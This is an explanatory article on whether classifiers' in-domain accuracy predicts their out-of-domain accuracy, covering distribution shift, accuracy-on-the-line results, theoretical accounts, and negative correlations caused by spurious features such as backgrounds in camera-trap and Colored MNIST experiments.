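# Does in-domain performance predict out-of-domain performance? Negative relations, overfitting and restricted ranges

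## What does it mean for in-domain scores to predict out-of-domain scores?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs, such as a diagnosis to a scan. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, on examples held out from training. When those examples come from the same source as the training data, the score is the classifier's in-domain (ID) performance. Its score on data from another source, such as a different hospital, country or year, is its out-of-domain (OOD) performance. Many papers call these "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" performance.

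The OOD score often matters more in use, but developers often cannot measure it in advance because they have no labelled data from the places where the classifier will work. They therefore practise ID selection, which means picking the model with the highest ID score and hoping that it will also do best elsewhere. Testing whether that hope is justified requires comparing many models to see whether those with higher ID scores also have higher OOD scores.

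### Seen and unseen places

Biologists count wild animals with camera traps, which are cameras set off by heat or motion. Each camera stays in one spot, so its background hardly changes. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used photographs from 20 of these cameras in the American Southwest and trained classifiers on the photographs from ten of the locations.

Their split follows the usual scheme. A training set (13,553 photographs) is used to fit the model's parameters. A validation set (3,484 photographs from the same ten locations) is used to compare settings and decide when to stop training. A test set (15,827 photographs from those locations, taken on other days) gives the final score. These three sets are ID data. The OOD data comes from the other ten locations and is also split into validation and test sets. A standard image network given the full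 frames mislabelled 19.06% of the ID test photographs and 41.04% of the OOD ones, although both sets came from the same region and had roughly the same overall mix of species.

*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, distinguishes three kinds of shift between domains. The thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) expresses each as a change in one factor of the joint distribution *p(x, y)*, where *x* is the input, here the photograph, and *y* is its label.

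| Shift | What changes | What stays | With camera traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, *p(x)* | the label for a given input, *p(y\|x)* | the same animals in front of new backgrounds |
| Label shift | the label frequencies, *p(y)* | the look of each class, *p(x\|y)* | more coyotes and fewer bobcats |
| Concept shift | the label for a given input, *p(y\|x)* | the inputs, *p(x)* | annotators in Britain write "elk" where Americans write "moose" |

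Whether a shift is covariate shift or concept shift can depend on what counts as the input. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) has a thought experiment in which most training pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert. If the backgrounds are swapped in another domain, the right label for each whole photograph stays the same, so this is covariate shift. But if the input is only the colour of the ground, the right label flips, which is concept shift. This matters for neural networks because they turn a photograph into an internal representation before they label it, and that representation may include the ground but not the animal. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) therefore allows *x* to be either raw data or a learned representation.

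In the worst case, the inputs stay the same and every label flips. No one could foresee this from the training data, and the textbook chapter concludes that nobody can learn a robust classifier without some assumption about how the two domains are related. Predicting OOD scores from ID scores also requires such an assumption, because no general law guarantees that one predicts the other.

### What training rewards

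Most classifiers come from empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Given *n* training examples and a loss function ℓ that is large when a prediction is bad, training adjusts the model *f* to make the average loss small:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

This average estimates the true risk, which is the expected loss over the whole distribution that the examples came from. The formula does not include other distributions. Any property of the photographs that helps lower the average is therefore worth using, even if it has nothing to do with animals.

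Such properties, or features, fall into three groups. A core feature, such as the outline of a cow, has the same link to the label in both domains. A spurious feature, such as grass, predicts the label in domain but predicts it less well, or in reverse, outside. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuisance feature as one that is irrelevant to the classification task. The scatter of twigs in one photo is an example, though a model can still use it to memorise that photo. Which group a feature belongs to depends on the pair of domains, so grass would not be spurious if it predicted cows equally well in both.

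Beery and colleagues give an example of what can happen otherwise. They ran a commercial recognition service on three pictures of cows. The service labeled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow".

### The plot

The standard way to compare the two scores across models is a scatter plot. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. Researchers train many models on data from one domain, varying the architecture, settings, random seed and amount of data. They test each model on held-out data from that domain and on data from another, then plot it as a dot, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The plotted models are called the model population, and any trend depends on which models are in it as much as on the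 data.

Older theory barely constrains the shape of this cloud. As Miller and colleagues explain, it typically guarantees only that the gap between a model's ID and out-of-domain accuracy is at most some distance between the two distributions. If that distance is 0.2, a model with 90% ID accuracy could have anywhere from 70% to 100% accuracy out of domain, and a model with 85% could have anywhere from 65% to 100%, so either model could be more accurate there.

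Many of these plots show transformed accuracies instead of plain percentages. Miller and colleagues use the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, 90% to about 1.28 and 99% to about 2.33. This stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 94% to 99% becomes about six times as long as the step from 50% to 55%. The transform is useful because accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a sloping straight line in plain percentages eventually reaches a limit. The probit scale has no such limits, and Miller and colleagues found that their trends were much closer to straight on it.

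A straight line on this scale is a curve in percentages. For example, if every model's OOD probit is its ID probit minus 0.5, a model with 50% ID accuracy has about 31% OOD accuracy, one with 90% has 78%, and one with 99% has 97%.

### Four questions for one plot

The claim that ID accuracy "predicts" OOD accuracy can mean different things, and the same plot can support one meaning and refute another.

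One is the size of the drop, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. On the plot, it is how far a dot lies below the diagonal where the two are equal. Beery and colleagues' network dropped about 22 points. But drops are hard to compare between models. On the line just described, the drop shrinks from 19 points to about 2 as the models get better, even though every model is exactly on the trend. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore introduced effective robustness, which is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy the trend predicts from its ID accuracy. On the plot, it is the dot's height above the trend line.

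The usual measure of the correlation's strength is Pearson's *r*, the covariance of the two scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 1 when all dots lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is little or no linear trend. Papers often report *R*² instead, which for a single straight-line fit is *r* squared. Squaring removes the sign, so a high *R*² can also come from a falling trend. Some studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) bases its score of predictiveness on Spearman's correlation.

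The slope is how much OOD scores rise for a given gain in ID score. Dots can lie perfectly on a line that barely rises. Then *r* is 1 and the model with the best ID score also has the best OOD score, but the OOD gain from choosing it is small.

Finally, a developer with one model to ship cares whether the top-ranked model is the same in both domains. A strong correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain scores doesn't guarantee that it is. The three invented models below are an example.

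| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% |
| B | 90% | 72% |
| C | 92% | 70% |

Pearson's *r* across the three models is 0.99 on the percentages and 0.98 on the probit scale, but selecting by in-domain score picks C, and B does better out of domain. Nearly all of the correlation comes from A, which scores far below the other two both in and out of domain, and which no developer would have shipped. Spearman's coefficient is only 0.5, because one of the three pairs, B and C, changes order out of domain.

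The mistake loses two points here, but it can lose far more. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) takes animal classifiers trained on camera-trap photographs from the Serengeti and tests them on photographs from the American Southwest. Several build on CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. CLIP with an adapter, a small trainable add-on, scored 84.77% in Africa and 16.17% in America. WildCLIP, whose image encoder had been retrained, scored only 68.73% in Africa but 37.52% in America. Even plain CLIP, with no training on the Serengeti photographs, scored 34.67% in America. Part of the drop comes from the labels, since the two collections do not contain the same species, but this affected both trained models. Anyone who chose between those two by their African scores would have picked the one with less than half the other's accuracy in America.

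### Five patterns

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks, drew such plots for 172 pairs of datasets and described four typical shapes. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) added a fifth shape, which Wenzel and colleagues had looked for but not seen, and matched each shape with a likely cause.

- A rising line. Models that do better in domain do better outside. Teney and colleagues associate this with mild shifts.
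- A vertical line. The models have nearly the same ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracies. On a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy that ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at a new hospital.
- A horizontal line near the bottom. ID accuracy varies, and every model fails outside, because the shift is so severe that nothing useful carries over.
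- No trend. The dots spread in both directions without order.
- A falling line, also called a negative relation or an inverse correlation. The models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy.

One plot can combine two of these patterns. Teney and colleagues show clouds of points that rise to a peak in OOD accuracy and then fall. A single correlation coefficient would not show this change in direction. Pearson's *r* is also undefined if the points lie on an exactly vertical or horizontal line, because one of the standard deviations is zero.

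Wenzel and colleagues attribute the vertical line to underspecification, as do Teney and colleagues. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many predictors with equally strong held-out performance in the training domain. Suppose that every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A model that uses the animal's outline and a model that uses the ground then both score 100%, so the data don't determine which one training returns. The random seed may determine it, or the tendency of networks to settle on the simpler feature, which Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call shortcut bias in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Wenzel and colleagues argued against another explanation for the vertical line, that the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad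 ones. If it were, the same architectures should do best on every dataset, but the order they saw looked largely random. Teney and colleagues also attribute the trendless cloud to underspecification, in tasks hard enough that ID accuracy varies too.

The falling line needs something stronger, which Teney and colleagues call misspecification: ERM raises ID performance and in doing so works against OOD performance. Suppose now that some photographs are too dark to show an outline. The ground then gives extra correct answers in domain, and the model with the best ID score has to use it. Where the backgrounds are swapped, the same habit produces errors. Under underspecification a robust model exists among those with the top ID score, and ID data cannot identify it. Under misspecification the top ID score and the top OOD score belong to different models, and ID selection leads away from the robust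 one. (Mucsányi and colleagues use "misspecification" more loosely, for any case in which a model has picked the wrong feature.)

### Two senses of overfitting

"Overfitting" has a classical meaning and a newer one, and arguments about robustness often slide between them.

In the classical sense, a model overfits to its training sample. Its accuracy on the training photographs keeps rising while its accuracy on held-out photographs from the same cameras falls, because it has begun to memorise incidental details, such as the twigs in particular photographs. Developers use an ID validation set to detect this, and they respond by stopping training earlier or regularising the model.

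In the newer sense, a model overfits to its training domain when its accuracy keeps rising on held-out photographs from the same cameras but falls at other locations. Teney and colleagues use this sense when they describe a point after which "the model overfits to ID data". The classical test would not detect this overfitting because held-out accuracy is still rising, and adding more held-out photographs from the same cameras would only measure that accuracy more precisely.

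Beery and colleagues guarded against both. They tracked validation accuracy at the training locations and at one location left out of training. In each experiment they saved two models, the one they expected to do best at the training locations and the one they expected to do best at new locations. To pick the second, they needed labelled photographs from a new location.

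## When do the two scores rise together, and why?

The first clear evidence of a rising line came from a search for a third kind of overfitting, in which models fit the quirks of a reused test set. For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same two public benchmarks: CIFAR-10, with small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with larger photographs in a thousand. Many of them tuned their models on the same test images they used to report scores. If the models had overfitted in this way, their rising scores would be a poor guide to performance on other images, even new photographs from the same source.

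### Old benchmarks, new photographs

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) recreated the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new pictures from the database that had supplied the originals, and two of the researchers labelled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs of about the same age as the originals from Flickr and paid online workers to confirm the labels, as ImageNet's makers had done. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new pictures.

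Every model lost accuracy, between 3 and 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between 11 and 14 on ImageNet. But the ranking barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed first, going from 98.4% to 95.5%. The best ImageNet model slipped to third, though its new score of 72.2% matched the new leader's to one decimal place. Straight lines in plain percentages summarised both plots well:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad\quad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

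These slopes count against overfitting to the test images. The later, higher-scoring models lost the least accuracy, although they came after more rounds of tuning and so should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every model's original score by about the same amount, but they thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. To test the effect of difficulty, they made three versions of the new ImageNet test set, which differed in the share of workers who had picked each picture as an example of its class. Accuracy fell by an average of 11.8 points when that share averaged 0.73, and rose by 2.1 points when it averaged 0.93. In all three versions, the models' original and new scores lay close to a straight line.

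Recht and colleagues also sketched how a change in difficulty could produce a line. Suppose each picture has a difficulty *t*, normally distributed with mean *m* and variance *v*, each model has a skill *s*, and the model's chance of a right answer is Φ(*s* − *t*). Its accuracy over the whole test set is then Φ((*s* − *m*)/√(*v* + 1)). On the probit scale, accuracy on either test set is a straight-line function of skill, so the two accuracies are straight-line functions of each other. They offered this as an illustration, not as the true cause. It makes the strong assumption that a single number describes a model, so no model can be good at cows on grass and bad at cows on sand.

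### Three thousand models

Miller and colleagues tested whether the pattern extended beyond remade test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, including those of partly trained versions. The models ranged from convolutional networks and vision transformers to older methods such as logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests. The table gives the fits on the probit scale. The slopes come from *Agreement-on-the-Line*, in which Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted their own lines to networks from the same collection, except for ImageNet, where they used 50 other networks.

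| Trained on | Tested on | Models | *R*² | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, the remake by Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a second remake | 1,060 | 0.997 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from ImageNet pictures | 949 | 0.991 | |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nearly the same classes from ImageNet pictures | 456 | 0.995 | |
| CIFAR-10 | the CIFAR-10 test set with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 | 0.83 |
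| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, the remake by Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 | 0.95 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | the same objects on new textures | 39 | 0.975 | |
| FMoW, satellite images from 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 | 0.95 |
| iWildCam, camera-trap photographs | other cameras | 66 pretrained, 63 not | 0.881 and 0.536 | 0.70 |

The slope for CIFAR-10.1 is 1.69 in percentages but only 0.84 on the probit scale, and the two are consistent. The fitted probit line has an intercept of −0.216, so it predicts 80.6% OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy and 87.9% for one with 95%. The five-point ID gain corresponds to an OOD gain of about seven points because the OOD scores are further from 100%.

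The relation also stayed linear when the models were built and trained differently. For three families of model on CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues varied the size, regularisation and optimiser settings. They also tested networks after each of 350 passes through the data, and trained on subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 training pictures. All these models stayed on the same line (*R*² of 0.99 against CIFAR-10.2). So a large network stopped early has about the same OOD accuracy as a weaker method trained to the end if their ID accuracies match.

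Parameter count follows the same pattern in *CNS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark that changes images gradually. Larger networks did better out of domain. But in one family, DeiT3, the extra parameters brought no benefit at equal ID accuracy. The partial correlation between size and OOD accuracy, controlling for ID accuracy, was −0.358.

Training on data from a third source could move models off the line. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images, and these networks landed further up the usual line. The same procedure gave a different line on the camera-trap photographs. ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10 landed above the CIFAR-10 line. Miller and colleagues conjectured that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helps with new camera traps but adds little for satellite images, which are all taken from directly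 overhead.

### Where they found no line

The clearest exception was Camelyon17, the set of tissue images on which models with equal ID accuracy differed so widely at a new hospital. Its *R*² was 0.40. Averaging each model over ten random seeds left *R*² at 0.39, so variation between seeds does not explain the low value. With this averaging, stopping training at the best ID validation score raised *R*² to 0.77. Randomly altering the colours of the training images, to imitate the different stains that hospitals use, raised it to 0.77 without averaging and 0.95 with it. However, the models trained with altered colours all had high ID accuracy, so their results do not show whether weaker models would fall on the same line.

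Part of the scatter may come from the test set. Its 85,054 OOD images are patches cut from only ten slides, so they are much more alike than that many separate samples would be. Miller and colleagues imitated this by making test sets of 10,000 aeroplane and cat pictures from altered copies of fewer originals. The linear fit was very poor with one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds (*R*² of 0.94 against 0.66).

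The choice of ID test set can also weaken the correlation. In an earlier version of the camera-trap data, the ID test photographs came from the same bursts of shots as the training photographs, which made many of them near-duplicates. The correlation was much weaker in that version. The pretrained models all had similarly high ID scores but very different OOD scores, so they formed a nearly vertical line when OOD score was plotted against ID score.

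The last and least expected exception came from CIFAR-10-C, a set of 19 artificial corruptions of the CIFAR-10 test images. With fog, the two scores lay almost perfectly on a line, but with plain Gaussian noise, independent and equally strong at every pixel, the linear fit had an *R*² of only 0.44.

### The Gaussian account

Miller and colleagues proposed a simple mathematical model that produces the line and explains the trouble with noise. Two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, are equally common. An input *x* is a list of *d* numbers, equal to the class mean (μ for one class and −μ for the other) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weight vector θ outputs the sign of θ·*x*.

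The classifier is right when *y*(θ·*x*) is positive. That quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. Therefore

$$\text{acc}_{\text{ID}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right), \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

The probit of the accuracy is just the ratio of signal to noise along the direction of θ.

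Out of domain, the mean becomes αμ + βΔ and the noise becomes γσ. Here α scales the old signal, γ scales the noise, and Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, which β multiplies. Putting these into the same formula gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

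The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so the first term is a straight line with that slope. The second term is the error. A random direction in a space of many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, which makes θ·Δ/‖θ‖ small. For any δ between 0 and 1, the size of the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}.$$

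Suppose the signal shrinks to 70% of its strength and the noise stays the same, so α/γ is 0.7. A classifier with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.842, which falls to 0.589 out of domain, giving an accuracy of about 72%. For a classifier with 90% ID accuracy, the probit falls from 1.282 to 0.897, giving about 81.5%. Both lose accuracy, but the second is still more accurate than the first.

The error term shrinks as the dimension grows, but it can still matter in high dimension. Miller and colleagues simulated this case with 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and σ ≈ 0.032. With those values the 95% bound is about 0.14 on the probit scale, which is four to five points of accuracy for the classifier at 72%. With 1,000 dimensions the bound would be ten times as large and would barely constrain the classifier's accuracy.

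The argument also needs the classifier θ to be independent of the shift Δ, which training on ID data alone ensures. The linear relation can fail if an adversary picks the shift after seeing the classifier, and pretraining on data that resembles the new domain can raise a classifier's OOD score above the line.

The theorem explains why the line is straight better than it explains where the line lies. Its line passes through 50% on both axes, whereas the six strong fits that Baek and colleagues report all have intercepts between −0.16 and −0.31. Those tasks have more than two classes, so the comparison is loose. The model of picture difficulty that Recht and colleagues sketch does allow a nonzero intercept, which is negative when the new pictures are harder on average.

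### Which changes in the noise break the line

So far the noise has been equally strong in every direction. Let its covariance matrix, which records how strong it is in each direction, be Σ in domain and Σ′ outside, with the class means unchanged. The two probits are then θ·μ/√(θᵀΣθ) and θ·μ/√(θᵀΣ′θ). If Σ′ is a multiple *c*Σ, the second is 1/√*c* times the first for every classifier, and the line survives. Suppose instead that the noise was uneven and the shift adds an equal amount *s*² in every direction. The squared ratio of the ID probit to the OOD probit is then

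$$\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma'\theta}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta} = 1 + \frac{s^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta},$$

which depends on θ, so no single line fits all classifiers.

Miller and colleagues simulated this with 500 directions, 490 with a noise variance of 1/2 and ten with 1/200. The shift added 1/8 to each variance, which multiplied it by 1.25 in the high-noise directions and by 26 in the low-noise ones. By the formula, a classifier that uses only the low-noise directions and has 90% ID accuracy falls to about 60%, while one that uses only the high-noise directions and has 80% falls to about 77%. The ranking reverses even though the shift only added noise. In the simulation, the classifiers with the highest OOD accuracy were those trained with a strong penalty on ‖θ‖².

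Real images are uneven in this way, so Miller and colleagues could test the explanation on them. They corrupted the CIFAR-10 test set again, this time with noise that had the same covariance as the images, and *R*² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters for that corruption, but it does not explain the results on Camelyon17.

### Models that get the same images right

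Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, found that more accurate models seldom misclassify images that less accurate ones get right. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of images. In 76% of pairs, this happened on less than 5% of images. If two models with 60% and 80% accuracy made their errors independently, it would happen on 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of images.

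Suppose three models have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and each gets right every image that the weaker ones do. The second model also gets right a batch that makes up 10% of the images, and the third adds another batch of 10%. Each batch may make up a larger or smaller share of the OOD images. If both grow to 12%, OOD accuracy rises by the same amount at each step, so the three models lie on a straight line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy. The line bends only if the two batches' shares change by different factors.

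The second assumption limits that bend by requiring that the frequency of each pattern of right and wrong answers among three models not change too much between the two distributions. The all-right and all-wrong patterns do not matter, because a change in them moves all three dots up or down together. For ImageNet and its remake, Mania and Sra found that a pattern with frequency *p* in domain always had a frequency between 0.69*p* − 0.005 and 1.38*p* + 0.008 out of domain. If the models are perfectly ordered, the middle one can then be at most 5.5 points off the line through the other two. If the weaker model of a pair can be right where the stronger one is wrong on up to 5% of all images, the limit is 8.4 points, according to a numerical search.

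Neither assumption is enough alone. Without the limit on the shift, perfectly ordered models with in-domain accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% can score 50%, 90% and 90% out of domain. Mania and Sra constructed a case that keeps the limit but has independent errors. In it, the same three models score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6% out of domain, so the second does worse than the first.

This account also gives less reason to think the probit scale is special. For the 66 ImageNet models, a straight line on that scale had an *R*² of 0.998, and a line with one bend, fitted to the plain percentages, had an *R*² of 0.997. Mania and Sra suggest that the excellent probit fit may be partly a coincidence.

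The Gaussian explanation specifies the data and the shift, and it covers only linear classifiers built without information about the shift's direction. Mania and Sra specify neither the data nor the type of classifier, but they assume that the models are similar and say they do not know why. Their conditions also fit CIFAR-10 less well than ImageNet, because rare patterns became up to 2.7 times as common on the remade CIFAR-10 test set. This greatly weakens their guarantee, yet the CIFAR-10 line is as straight as ImageNet's. A developer also needs labelled OOD data to check their second condition.

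### What the line does not establish

Miller and colleagues limited their conjecture to particular shifts, such as CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, and to models trained by ERM on the ID data. They proposed that the OOD accuracy of every such model is within one percentage point of the value on the line. A model outside that group can easily break the rule. For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 model has 95% accuracy in domain and 87.9% on CIFAR-10.1, and half of its answers are replaced with random guesses among the ten classes. Its accuracies fall to 52.5% and 48.9%, but the fitted line predicts 43.5% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 52.5% in domain, so the altered model is about five points above the line. This artificial example shows that the line depends on which models are plotted and how they were trained.

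For the same reason, the line is more useful for choosing between models than for deciding how to change one. If two classifiers were trained in the usual ways and the shift has a tight line, the one with the higher ID score will probably have the higher OOD score. But a change that raises a classifier's ID score will not necessarily raise its OOD score. Miller and colleagues found that longer training, more data from the same source and better settings raised both scores on CIFAR-10. Learning to recognise near-duplicates of the training photographs, however, would raise the ID score on the early camera-trap split without improving performance on new cameras.

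The plotted shifts are also a selection. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular benchmarks with a rising line lack harmful changes in spurious features. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that a rising line over a whole test set can hide groups of examples for which the relation does not hold. Mania and Sra's accounting shows that a model with a higher ID score does worse out of domain exactly when the out-of-domain images that only the weaker model gets right outnumber those that only the stronger one gets right. Images that only the weaker model gets right are rare in domain among ImageNet models, but a different shift could make them common.

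## How can the best model in domain be the worst elsewhere?

A simple shift can make such images common. In an invented example, a classifier can use two features to tell cows from camels. The animal's outline, the core feature, is often half hidden and indicates the right label 75% of the time in both domains. The background, the spurious feature, indicates the right label 90% of the time in domain but only 10% of the time out of domain, where the usual backgrounds are swapped.

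Suppose each model follows the background on a randomly chosen share *p* of the inputs and the outline on the rest. Its accuracies, in per cent, are

$$\text{ID} = 75(1-p) + 90p = 75 + 15p, \qquad \text{OOD} = 75(1-p) + 10p = 75 - 65p.$$

| Share *p* that follows the background | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 82.5% | 42.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

These models lie on a downward-sloping straight line (Pearson's *r* = −1). Each additional point of ID accuracy is associated with a drop of about 4.3 points in out-of-domain accuracy. The model with the best ID score does worse than a coin toss in the other domain.

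Training still works as intended. Suppose the two features make their errors independently for any given label. They then disagree on 30% of ID images, and in those cases the background is right three times as often as the outline (22.5% of all images against 7.5%), so no combination of the two can score above 90% in domain. With enough data, ERM reaches *p* = 1, and a held-out ID test correctly ranks that model first.

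The two extreme models don't look unusual in domain. The outline model is right and the background model wrong on 7.5% of ID images, within the 9% that Mania and Sra found for pairs of ImageNet models. In the other domain, this happens on 67.5% of images. The share could have risen to at most 12% if the shift had stayed within the limits Mania and Sra measured between ImageNet and its remake.

### When the slope is negative

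Let *c* be the reliability of the core feature, and let *s* and *t* be the reliability of the background in domain and outside. The two accuracies are then *c* + *p*(*s* − *c*) and *c* + *p*(*t* − *c*). Eliminating *p* gives

$$\text{OOD} = c + \frac{t-c}{s-c}\,(\text{ID} - c).$$

The slope (*t* − *c*)/(*s* − *c*) is negative whenever *c* lies between *s* and *t*. Usually this means the background is more reliable than the outline in domain and less reliable outside it (*s* > *c* > *t*). The opposite order (*s* < *c* < *t*) also makes the slope negative, but it requires the background to be more reliable in the new domain than in the training domain.

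The slope can be negative even if the background is better than guessing outside the domain. If the background were right 60% of the time there, the slope would be −1, because models that rely on it don't use the outline, which is right 75% of the time. When *s* equals *c*, both features give the same ID score, which is the underspecified case, and the line is vertical because the formula divides by zero.

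The formula also assumes that the models differ only in *p*. If they instead all follow the background equally often but differ in how well they recognise outlines, each extra point of outline accuracy adds 1 − *p* points to both scores, and the line rises with a slope of 1. The same two domains can therefore produce either trend, depending on how the models differ.

### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced Colored MNIST, a dataset that reproduces this trade-off with trained networks. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below five. The researchers flipped a random quarter of the labels, so a model that recognises every digit correctly scores 75%. They then coloured each picture red or green so that the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain.

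A network trained by ERM scored 87.4% in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. A network that saw the same pictures in grey scored 73.5% and 73.0%. (Colour alone gives 85% on average in the training domains, and no rule can do better on new pictures from them, so the 87.4% must include some memorised training pictures.)

The paper proposes invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which adds a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows when the optimal final step from features to label differs between the training domains. A weight λ sets the penalty's strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary ERM. The IRM network scored 70.8% in the training domains, about 17 points below the ERM network, and 66.9% in the test domain, about 50 points above it.

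Accuracy on held-out data is the obvious guide for choosing λ. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, tested how well it works on Colored MNIST. In the training domains, colour matched the label 100% and 90% of the time. The team trained networks with IRM and with REx, a method that penalises differences in loss between training domains, 500 times at each setting of λ (0, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000). They compared accuracy in a nearby test domain with what they call OOD accuracy, the lowest accuracy across all the domains they wanted the model to handle.

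When the colour matched 80% of the time in the test domain, the relation was negative throughout, with stronger penalties giving higher OOD accuracy but lower test accuracy. When it matched 70% of the time, test accuracy was highest at λ = 50 for both methods, but the networks trained with that setting did worse than random guessing in the worst domain.

The second result is partly surprising because a colour that is right 70% of the time is less reliable than the digit, so by the formula above, networks that ignore colour should have done better in the test domain. But the relation was negative over only part of the range of λ. Strong penalties probably also made the networks worse at reading digits, since the IRM network in the original experiment scored below the grey-picture network in both the training and test domains.

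The test domain differed from both training domains, so strictly this was not ID selection. The failure is more worrying for that reason, because labelled data from a new domain is the usual remedy. Ye and colleagues give the example of a developer who has pictures of cows in grassland, woods and forest. All three places are green, so a model that relies on colour does well in each and fails in the desert. In another experiment, they held out each of three Colored MNIST domains in turn. ERM beat IRM on the held-out domain every time, although IRM was consistently better in the worst domain.

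### A regression in which nothing reverses

In the examples so far, the spurious feature points the wrong way in the worst domain. Teney and colleagues give a theorem about a milder change, in which it only becomes noisier. They use a data model close to the one that Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, had used to study overfitting in IRM. The model predicts a number *y* instead of a class:

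$$y = \gamma\cdot x_{\text{core}} + \varepsilon, \qquad x_{\text{spu}} = y + \alpha_e\,\eta.$$

Here ε and η are independent noise, and the weights γ are the same in both domains. Each spurious feature is *y* plus noise whose strength, α*ₑ*, depends on the domain *e*.

The theorem concerns a linear regression that uses some of these features, with the coefficients that minimise its mean squared error on ID data. Adding one more spurious feature and refitting lowers the ID loss, but raises the OOD loss if the new feature's noise changes enough between the domains.

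The first half holds because the larger regression can match the old loss by giving the new feature a coefficient of zero, and can lower it with a nonzero coefficient. The loss falls because the feature carries extra information about *y*.

For the second half, the proof splits the OOD loss into two parts. The first is the loss with the best coefficients for the OOD data, and it also falls when the regression gains a feature. The second is the extra loss from using the ID coefficients instead, and it contains a term that grows with the square of α²_ID − α²_OOD, the change in the new feature's noise variance. If that change is large enough, the extra loss outweighs the fall in the first part.

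The formula printed in the theorem contains a mistake, in both the preprint and the final version. It calculates the OOD losses with coefficients fitted on OOD data. With those coefficients the OOD loss could not rise, for the same reason that the ID loss cannot. The theorem needs coefficients fitted on ID data and applied to both domains, and the proof in the appendix correctly starts from these. The formula also subtracts the losses in the wrong order.

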